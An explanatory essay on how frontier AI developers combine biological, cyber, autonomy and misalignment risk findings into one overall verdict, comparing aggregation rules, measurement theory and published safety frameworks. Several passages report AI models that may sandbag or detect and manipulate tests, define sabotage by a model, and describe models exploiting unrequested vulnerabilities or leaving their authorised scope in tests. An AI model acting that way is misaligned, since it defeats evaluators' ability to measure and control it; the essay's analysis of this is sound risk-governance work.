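# Combining biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks into one overall judgment

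## The four risk domains and the decision that needs one verdict

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish assessments of the catastrophes their own systems could cause. The practice dates from late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By mid-2025 more than a dozen firms had written such policies, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association. The policies cover a few dangers so severe that a company might hold back a model because of them, and leave most everyday complaints about AI, such as political bias or bad advice, to other rules.

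A company assesses biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks separately, because they call for different specialists and different tests. Each separately assessed kind of catastrophic risk is called a risk domain. The company must then decide whether to proceed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that much of the danger from frontier AI could stem from a small number of these go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. To base such a decision on the assessments, the company needs an overall verdict, meaning a single statement about the total risk of a model or of everything the company does.

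### One decision, many readers

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2 outside the company, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about a further delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the essay as announcing a pause in general release. The two accounts differ on what stopped, but both describe a decision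 about whole models.

The decision needs one verdict because a model is one set of numerical weights, and the same weights are used to answer questions about viruses, write code and operate computers. Developers can attach safeguards to a single domain, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, with exemptions for vetted users. But they cannot split a training run to start the biological part and postpone the cyber part. OpenAI's hesitation over Astra shows that one bad finding can be enough to slow a release. It doesn't show what to do in the harder case, in which the findings in all four domains are somewhat worrying but none is alarming.

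Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what the company will develop or deploy. The assessment also goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At least 200 employees see the full text, the public gets a redacted version, and outside reviewers may receive a nearly complete copy and publish their comments.

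Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must contain a finding for each threat, an overall risk assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy has pages on the individual threats, but its item on combining them is a single sentence: "We will provide an overall risk assessment."

That may be enough for the two people who decide, since they know what they had in mind, but an outside reader has a harder time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the assessment does not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk in that area. A reader who agrees with METR cannot work out how far the overall verdict should move without knowing how Anthropic combined the parts into that verdict.

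### Four domains that differ in kind

Biological risk is the risk that people use a model to make and release a pathogen or toxin. Developers usually assess it together with the risks from chemical weapons, and often from radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic distinguishes two versions. In the first, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce a known type of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, and develops a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

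Cyber risk is likewise mostly a matter of human misuse. The Frontier Model Forum considers attackers who use a model to find vulnerabilities, write exploits, and strike critical infrastructure, perhaps several systems at once. Developers disagree about whether to treat this risk as catastrophic. OpenAI slowed a release over it, while Anthropic left cyber out of the core threats in its August 2026 assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd, though he understood the argument that cyber harm is not catastrophic enough on its own. But a risk too small to stop a release by itself may still matter when added to others, and a company that leaves it out of the total cannot tell whether it does.

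Autonomy is a capability. It refers to how much a system can get done over a long stretch of work without a person directing it, and it doesn't require an attacker or bad intentions. Developers worry most about autonomy in AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. The harm would come from the consequences of such fast progress, which could upset the balance of power between states and bring on the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

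Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims that conflict with what its developers and users want. In a trial assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from human misuse because it starts from the model's own behaviour. How much harm a misaligned model can do depends on its capabilities. It is a nuisance if it can do very little, but it could cause a catastrophe if it can work unsupervised, break into networks or design pathogens.

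The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage by a model as tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, and it measures the harm of sabotage by that catastrophe. If sabotage made a transformative global catastrophe 50% more likely, Anthropic would count the expected harm as about half of what it assigns to the catastrophe risk itself. In that sense, the severity of misalignment depends on the severity of other dangers, so adding up the domains could count the same deaths twice.

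Some organizations don't separate autonomy and misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum covers both in a single domain, "advanced autonomous behavior", and Anthropic classifies sabotage as an autonomy threat. But there is good reason to separate them, because the evidence for each is so different. Testers can measure a capability such as autonomy by setting tasks and counting successes. A model may underperform on purpose, but a success still shows that it has the capability. A capable model could hide a disposition such as misalignment, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Findings of "low" for autonomy and for misalignment can therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

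### Three questions that one verdict may answer

People who ask for an overall verdict do not always want the same thing.

Judging whether the total risk is acceptable requires a limit on the total, which separate limits for each domain do not provide. Four risks that are each just within their own limit may add up to more than anyone would have accepted as a total.

Some decisions only require ranking models by risk, such as when a company compares a new model with its predecessor or with what competitors already offer. But a ranking doesn't show whether the risk of either model is tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each pass while adding a small amount of risk over what already exists, and the overall level of risk rises.

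The remaining question is whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that when companies set limits on risk, they normally count only harm, and that benefits are considered when someone decides how much risk to accept. Answering the question therefore requires an assessment of the benefits, which work on the four domains cannot provide.

The answers to these questions can differ. A model may be safer than the one it replaces but still too dangerous, or it may pose a small risk but offer even smaller benefits. Anthropic keeps the questions separate to some extent. Its policy lists the overall risk assessment and the weighing of benefits as different items, and if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve it as well as the two executives. Readers can easily read too much into an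 overall verdict of "low" if the developer doesn't say which question it answers.

### Probability, severity, scales and ceilings

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Likelihood is meaningful only for a stated event over a stated period, such as one year. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

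Assessors can state both quantities as numbers, but more often they use an ordinal scale, such as low, medium and high. Such a scale puts the levels in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. Medium could be three times worse than low or a thousand times worse, and the step from medium to high may be a different size.

Risks in this field are often described in words because the numerical estimates are poor. Nuclear engineers can often draw on historical failure rates of components. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that the existing figures often come from consulting experts. Koessler and colleagues consider the estimates so unreliable that they advise companies, for now, to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Many findings therefore take the form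 "the model cannot yet do this" rather than a probability.

A domain ceiling is the highest level of risk that a company or regulator accepts in a single domain. Other industries have had numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In 2024, when Koessler and colleagues wrote, frontier AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this sort.

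An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the findings for several domains into one overall verdict. It may be a formula, or it may be a discussion among executives who read four chapters and talk until they agree. Such a discussion still counts as a rule, but nobody outside the room can check it.

### Model A and Model B

Aggregation rules are easiest to compare on the same case. The two models below and all their figures are invented, because no developer has published numbers this exact, and with real findings much of the argument would be about the inputs rather than the rules.

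| Domain | Model A: annual probability of a catastrophe | Model B: annual probability of a catastrophe | Domain ceiling | Deaths, or their equivalent, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.09% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Cyber | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Autonomy | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Misalignment | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100,000 (the least certain figure) |

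A probability of 0.09% a year means nine chances in 10,000. Model A is just under the ceiling in every domain. Model B exceeds the ceiling by a fifth in biology and is far below it in the other domains. Each catastrophe counts once, in the domain where it starts, so a pathogen released by a misaligned model counts under misalignment. The word "equivalent" in the last column is mainly for cyber, where much of the damage would be economic. It requires an exchange rate between money and lives, which the example simply assumes.

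Some rules need ratings instead of percentages. For those, the same probabilities translate into four levels.

| Rating level | Annual probability of a catastrophe in the domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.03% to under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% to under 1% |
| 4 | 1% or more |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the domain ceiling. The levels are also unequal in width. Level 2 spans roughly a factor of three in probability and level 3 a factor of ten, while level 4 extends up to certainty. The ratings depend only on probability, so cyber and biology can both be rated level 2 even though the deaths involved differ by a factor of 200.

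The ceiling in this example is not a proposal. At one in 1,000 a year, it is ten times the British nuclear limit on the risk of death to one member of the public, yet it applies to events that kill thousands. The example has no figures for benefits, so we cannot use it to judge whether either model is worth its risk. It also does not show whether a bad year in one domain makes a bad year in another more likely.

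## Whether risks without a common unit can be combined at all

The table for Models A and B has a column of deaths "or their equivalent". With that column filled in, combining the domains is mostly arithmetic. Real assessments have no such column. One team may find that a model gives modest help to a beginner in biology, while another finds no sign of hidden aims. It isn't obvious that anyone can add those two findings, or even say which is more worrying.

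### Four things that may be missing

People who say that these risks have no common unit may have quite different problems in mind.

Risks may lack a common unit because the harms are of different sorts. A pandemic kills people, while a cyberattack on banks mostly causes financial losses. A model that its developers can no longer shut down takes away human control, perhaps without killing anyone in the first year. Even the definition of risk is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that followed the general standard could list losing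 its lead over a competitor alongside a pandemic. An exchange rate between the harms would solve the problem, but any particular rate, such as a price on a death, is open to dispute.

People who say these risks lack a common unit may mean that the ratings don't specify how far apart the levels are. Suppose a model is rated "medium" for biology and "low" for cyber, and its successor is rated "low" for biology and "medium" for cyber. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the fall in biological risk is bigger than the rise in cyber risk. If the assessors had a probability in mind when they chose each rating, they may be able to use those probabilities to compare the two changes.

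Probabilities can also differ in kind. If a model breaks into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts, the 30% is an observed frequency. Nobody can get the annual probability of a catastrophe from misalignment by counting, because there is no long record of years with and without one, so that probability is a degree of belief, a number for how confident somebody is. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes a similar gap between floods, for which hydrologists have decades of river measurements, and terrorist attacks, which may have no precedent. It notes that even for well-studied hazards, estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Frequencies and degrees of belief can still be added, because they obey the same arithmetic, and Bayesian statisticians routinely merge them into one distribution.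 But if most of the total comes from guesses, the total is also a guess, even if the rest was measured carefully.

The hardest problem is that some values may be impossible to trade off against each other. If the members of a board were asked how many deaths would be as bad as humanity permanently losing control of its own institutions, one member might refuse to give a number because she thinks no number would be right. Further research might improve the probability estimates, but it wouldn't change her mind.

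### What each type of scale permits

Measurement theory is most useful for ratings. In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and years later its 19 members still disagreed about what measurement was. To resolve the disagreement, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He also proposed that scales differ in how far we can change the numerals without spoiling the scale.

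| Scale | Changes that leave the scale intact | Example | What becomes legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football players | Counting cases, finding the commonest class |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
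| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Ratios such as "twice as much" |

Each type also permits everything in the rows above it. Deaths and money are on ratio scales, so it makes sense to say that one event kills twice as many people as another. The four rating levels for Models A and B are only ordinal.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle behind the table: since inches and centimetres represent length equally well, we should use only statistics that remain valid when we switch from one to the other. The same test applies to statements. "The biological rating went up since last year" stays true if we renumber the levels without changing their order. "The biological rating doubled" may be true with the levels numbered 1 to 4 and false with other numbers. Adding ratings across domains also fails the test, because renumbering the levels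 can change which model has the higher total.

The National Research Council encountered this problem when officials at the Department of Homeland Security presented an index of protective measures in which a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. None of the officials could say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything for vulnerability. They went on to compare other security measures on the same index.

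Stevens tolerated some calculations that broke his rules. He acknowledged that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, but warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, went further and criticised using his typology to guide statistical software, which in their view ignored both the classical objections and decades of progress in data analysis. Their criticism is stronger where analysts can check a doubtful average against new data. A company that averages its risk ratings has no record of catastrophes to check the averages against, so it has more reason to follow Stevens's rules strictly.

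Passing Stevens' test doesn't make a statistic sensible either. The median is legitimate on an ordinal scale, but Model B's median rating is level 1, the lowest, which hides the one domain where Model B exceeds its ceiling.

All of this assumes that the domains share a scale. If each team drew up its own, far fewer comparisons remain valid. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009), a survey of the mathematics, requires a function that combines ratings from independent scales to keep the same ranking when each domain's ratings are relabelled by any order-preserving function, which can differ between domains. The survey calls this a much stronger condition than the one for a single shared scale.

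Even a rule that does no arithmetic and only picks the highest rating requires the domains' scales to be calibrated to each other. Suppose that on a shared scale, Model A is rated 2 in every domain, while Model B is rated 3 in biology and 1 elsewhere. Under this rule, B is riskier. Now suppose the cyber team uses its own scale, which keeps the same order but on which everyone else's level 2 is a 4. Model A's cyber rating becomes 4, so A now ranks as riskier than B, whose highest rating is still 3, even though neither model has changed.

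"Low" for biology and "low" for cyber are therefore comparable only on the measure the teams used for calibration. In the invented example, that measure is annual probability, not the number of deaths.

### Incommensurable is not the same as incomparable

A shared scale doesn't settle what to do about the board member who won't trade control for lives. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and they use the main terms differently. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls two things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure", though she adds that there are many ways to lack one. Joseph Raz, who did much to start the modern debate, uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Chang separates them, which is more useful here. Harms are incommensurable if no unit measures how much worse one is than the other. They are incomparable if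 we can't rank them or relate their badness in any other positive way.

Harms that have no common unit are often easy to compare. A pandemic that kills a million people is worse than a cyberattack that closes one bank for an afternoon, and we can tell this without measuring both on the same scale. The lack of a common unit becomes a serious obstacle only if some harms also cannot be compared at all.

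The small-improvement argument is the best-known attempt to show that such cases exist. Raz's example was a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In a version about risk, one model carries a risk of a pandemic, another carries a risk that people permanently lose control of their institutions, and we know both probabilities exactly.

1. A careful board judges that neither model is safer than the other.
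2. Engineers reduce the probability of a pandemic from 0.090% to 0.089% and change nothing else. The improved model is safer than the original.
3. The board still doesn't judge the improved model safer than the one that threatens human control.
4. So the original pair were not equally safe. If they had been, any improvement to one would have made it the safer of the two.

If all this is right, neither model is safer and they are not equally safe, which exhausts the usual possibilities.

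The second premise is hard to deny, but the board's two judgements are weaker. Real board members might hesitate simply because they know too little, and with AI that could nearly always be the explanation. Nobody can tell a 0.090% risk from a 0.089% one, so a board would hesitate even if the harms were comparable. The example avoids this problem only by stipulating that the board knows the probabilities.

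The main reply still holds under the stipulation. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza 2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Safer" may be vague in the way "bald" is. For some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle it. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that one of the two models is safer, whereas incomparability requires it to be false that either is.

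Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that none of the three usual relations holds in some cases, but denies that the items are therefore incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", and defends it with a chain of small steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with artists. To apply the argument to risk, suppose the imagined pandemic became a little smaller at each step until it killed one person. That is clearly less bad than humanity losing control of its institutions, so those two harms are comparable. A small change in the number of deaths can't make comparable things incomparable, so the original harms were comparable too. Critics dispute the argument, which resembles the fallacy that nobody is bald because one hair never makes the difference.

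A board can act without knowing which of these views is right, because on all of them some pairs of risks are easy to rank, others are not, and the hard pairs still require a decision. But on one analysis of parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If two risks are on a par in this sense, two companies with the same findings could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. An outside reviewer could then fault a company's reasoning, but not its verdict alone.

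### Whether every decision already contains a rule

One argument for dismissing this question as idle is partly right, but it proves less than it seems to. According to this argument, release is a yes-or-no choice that depends on findings in several domains, so some rule already leads from the findings to the choice, and a company that declines to aggregate is only hiding its rule.

Besides releasing a model or withholding it, a company can delay release, admit only vetted users, or add a filter in one domain. It must still choose among these options, and waiting is a choice even if nobody records it as one.

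At a particular company, the choice might not depend on several domains. If executives look only at the biological findings, they have nothing to combine. But then they have given the other domains no influence, which is drastic, and they would have to explain why they assessed those domains.

The argument weakens when it infers that there is a rule. If even a discussion counts as a rule, then there is one by definition. But in ordinary speech a rule also has to give the same answer when the facts are the same, and a committee may not do that. There would be no hidden rule for outsiders to discover if, for example, the committee released a model in March and withheld one with identical findings in June because a different person chaired the meeting.

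Outsiders can't tell from a single decision which rule produced it. Suppose a company releases Model A and withholds Model B. It may have applied a separate ceiling to each domain, or it may have looked only at biology. But we can exclude a rule based on the sum of the four probabilities, because the sum is higher for A (0.36%) than for B (0.15%). A long series of decisions would exclude more rules, but companies release too few models for outsiders to learn much this way.

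A decision-maker has to get from many findings to one choice, but she can explain how she did it without a formula. An adviser who isn't making the decision can leave the findings separate without hiding anything.

A defender of separate findings can also object that aggregation doesn't require an exchange rate. A company can set a ceiling for each domain and release a model only if it is under all of them. This rule compares each risk only with the ceiling for its own domain. It works even when every team has its own scale, because renaming a scale's levels renames its ceiling too. Under this rule, Model A passes and Model B fails without anyone having to put a monetary value on a life.

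That objection refutes the view that one verdict requires one unit. But separate ceilings show only whether a model passes. They do not give the size of the total risk, and they can't rank two passing models unless one is at least as safe in every domain. The problem of comparing different harms also returns when someone asks how the ceilings were chosen. In the example, the ceiling is 0.1% a year both for an event that kills a million people and for one that kills 5,000. Whoever set those ceilings may never have compared the two events, but they allowed the same probability for both, and it is reasonable to ask whether they meant to.

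### Two bodies that declined to produce a single measure

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, faced a similar task in its 2001 report. Governments had agreed in a United Nations convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but had not settled how much warming was dangerous. In *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues sorted the harms into five "reasons for concern": damage to unique systems such as coral reefs, the unequal distribution of impacts, total damage worldwide, extreme weather, and large singular events such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

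They plotted all five concerns against the rise in global temperature. That gave the five a shared axis, but temperature measures the cause and not the harm. They refused to say which concern mattered most or to merge them into a single "bottom line", and they doubted that a unified measure would be possible, "or perhaps even appropriate". Their scientific reason was that existing estimates of total damage left out unique systems, whose losses are hard to sum, and that researchers had only begun to study the large singular events. They also wrote that how much harm is acceptable is a value judgement, and they left it to the reader.

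One of the five concerns, total damage, is itself a sum, which economists usually express as a share of world output. Smith and colleagues kept it alongside the other four concerns, but warned that it lets gains for some people cancel losses for others and that its weights are subjective. An AI company could likewise publish a total alongside its separate findings.

Smith and colleagues were less cautious in their summary chart than in their text. The chart shades all five rows from white to dark grey as the impacts get worse. A reader who sees the same grey for damaged reefs and for lost output may well think the two are equally bad, though Smith and colleagues had declined to compare them.

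The IPCC kept the approach. In *Assessing key vulnerabilities and the risk from climate change*, Schneider, Semenov and colleagues (2007) concluded that no single metric could describe or rank the most important vulnerabilities, and instead listed seven criteria, including the size, timing and reversibility of an impact. The five reasons for concern were still in use two decades after their introduction, in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment.

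The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis at the request of Congress. The department deals with terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics, and wanted a single measure of risk. The council distinguished integrated analysis, which puts all risks into a common metric, from comparative analysis, which examines them side by side without converting them. It recommended comparative analysis and concluded that no meaningful indicator could combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters.

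The council gave three reasons: the threat of terrorism is too uncertain, its social consequences are hard to analyse, and analysts assess the two kinds of risk by different methods. It stressed that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to what defenders do. Financial firms can combine their risks because they have a single measure, economic capital, which is the money a firm needs to survive its worst outcomes. The department had no such measure. The council thought that switching to qualitative methods wouldn't have helped much either, because they also produce results in different metrics.

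Some of this applies to AI. Attackers who use a model to build weapons or break into networks adapt as terrorists do, and a misaligned model that recognises tests might also behave like an adversary. The contrast with natural disasters applies less well. No AI domain has data comparable to a century of river measurements, so our knowledge of the four risks may differ less than our knowledge of floods and bombings does. The council's advice was about the department's abilities and the science "at this time", and it did not claim to show that combining such risks is impossible in principle.

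The National Research Council suggested that analysts identify options that various stakeholders find adequate, and that leaders then use their best judgement to choose among them. If analysts do combine several dimensions of risk, for instance in a weighted sum, the Council wanted them to keep and report the separate estimates so that readers can see what went into the total.

The council was more hopeful about comparing ways to reduce risk than about comparing the risks themselves. A good public health service helps against both a biological attack and a natural epidemic, so analysts can credit it with both benefits without deciding which threat is worse. Better protection against the theft of an AI model's weights might similarly reduce both biological and cyber risks, since a thief could use the weights for either kind of attack. But if a company can afford only one of two safeguards,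 and one helps more with biological risk and the other with cyber risk, it still has to weigh those risks against each other.

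## Letting the worst domain decide

The simplest aggregation rule gives the whole model the highest rating that it received in any domain. If r₁ to rₙ are the ratings for n domains on a shared scale, the overall verdict is

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

Under this worst-domain rule, Model A has a 2 in all four domains, so it gets an overall 2. Model B has a 3 for biology and a 1 everywhere else, so it gets an overall 3. A company that releases only models rated 2 or lower would release A and withhold B.

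Separate ceilings lead to the same two decisions, but they give only a pass or a fail, while the maximum also gives a level. If every ceiling is at the same level of a shared scale, the two procedures always give the same release decision, because the highest rating is within the limit exactly when all the ratings are. If the ceilings differ, the decisions can differ too. For example, a company that tolerated a 3 in cyber but only a 2 in biology would release a model whose only 3 is for cyber and withhold one whose only 3 is for biology, although both have an overall rating of 3.

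A company that has probabilities can also combine separate ceilings into a single level by dividing each domain's probability by that domain's ceiling and taking the largest result. Anything above 1 fails, so Model A passes at 0.9 and Model B fails at 1.2. The number measures how close a model is to its nearest ceiling. It is a poor guide to the amount of risk, because raising every ceiling tenfold would cut the number to a tenth without making anybody safer.

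### How persuasion made GPT-4o a "medium" risk

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the worst-domain rule. It called for rating each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The highest rating became the model's overall risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower.

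OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) applies the rule to a model that handles text, sound and images. GPT-4o scored low in three categories, and some of its test results were well below what a higher rating would require. It completed none of the end-to-end self-replication tasks in 100 trials. In hacking competitions it solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

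To test persuasion, OpenAI compared political articles written by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers and measured how far each moved readers' opinions. The model's articles were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put text marginally over the threshold for medium risk that OpenAI had registered in advance. Speech scored low, with the model's audio clips having 78% of the effect of human recordings and its conversations 65% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated persuasion by its higher score, text, and then rated the whole model by its highest category, persuasion, which made GPT-4o medium risk overall.

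The label did not affect the release, because a medium rating allowed it. But a reader who saw only "medium" could not tell whether the risk involved newspaper-style articles or nerve gas.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This second version of the policy tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions.

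If we apply the shorter list to the old findings, the highest remaining score for GPT-4o is low. The overall verdict falls by a level, though nobody has altered the model or repeated a test. (The comparison has to borrow the old scale, because the second version also abolished the levels "low" and "medium".)

This could happen under any rule that takes the highest score. Removing a category can lower that score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, so a company that uses the worst-domain rule has a standing incentive to assess fewer domains. If GPT-4o had scored "high" for persuasion, removing the category would have allowed a release that the rule had forbidden. There's no sign that OpenAI had this in mind, since GPT-4o had long been public and had never been blocked. Still, thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk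 areas. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels for it. A domain without a rating can't be the highest, so manipulation would have no effect under a worst-domain rule until somebody defined its levels.

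### The framework OpenAI uses now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework and needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

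The framework no longer produces an overall rating. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part in its work. The framework now sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

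Each category in effect has its own limit on the risk remaining after safeguards. Strong safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability in the same category, but a reassuring result in biology does not offset the risk in cyber.

OpenAI uses the phrase "overall risk of severe harm" in one place. If another developer releases a model that is comparably dangerous in some category without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that category, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause includes no method for measuring that risk.

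### What happened to Astra and its successor

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and by 1 September it had concluded that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took over the host computer. In an internal benchmark of 20 serious vulnerabilities, it also found and used two that nobody had asked it to find.

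OpenAI released the model two days later without lowering the rating. It had paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest training run until 28 August, and strengthened its safeguards until it judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow.

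A company that refused to release any model with a top risk rating in its worst domain would not have released Astra. OpenAI's 2023 rule was less strict because it took safeguards into account, but it would still have required a stated score of medium or lower with them in place. The 2026 announcement rates Astra's capability as Critical and calls the remaining risk acceptable, but it gives no score for that risk to compare with the next model's.

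The remedy stayed within the domain that caused the trouble, which is a practical advantage of looking at domains one at a time. OpenAI could restrict hacking without restricting help with chemistry homework. But OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

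In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding concerns misalignment, which is not one of the framework's three tracked categories. The framework covers misalignment indirectly, by requiring highly capable models to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour. The highest of the three capability ratings would therefore not have reflected the finding that stopped the release.

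OpenAI released a model with the top rating in one domain and withheld its successor over a domain that has no rating. Taking the highest score as the overall judgment doesn't explain either decision. Both are consistent with requiring the remaining risk to be "sufficiently" low in every domain, but an outsider can't confirm that OpenAI applied this requirement, because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold.

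### Coloured zones in Shanghai and two tests in Brussels

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, grades risks by colour. A yellow line marks an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable threshold. A model in the green zone is fit for routine deployment with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

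The laboratory tested 18 models in seven risk areas and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. A few reasoning models were yellow for self-replication or deception, and most models were yellow for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in yellow for biology and chemistry. They assigned no colour for collusion between AI agents, which they thought impossible to assess from capabilities alone.

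The researchers reported these results area by area and gave no model an overall colour. If they had used each model's worst colour, most of the 18 models would have been yellow because of persuasion, the same category that decided GPT-4o's rating. The label would hardly have distinguished a model that was yellow in one area from one that was yellow in four. It would also have depended on how they treated risks they could not rule out. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't exclude that it was. That is a cautious policy for a single domain, but when the worst domain sets the overall rating, one unresolved doubt decides the rating of the whole model.

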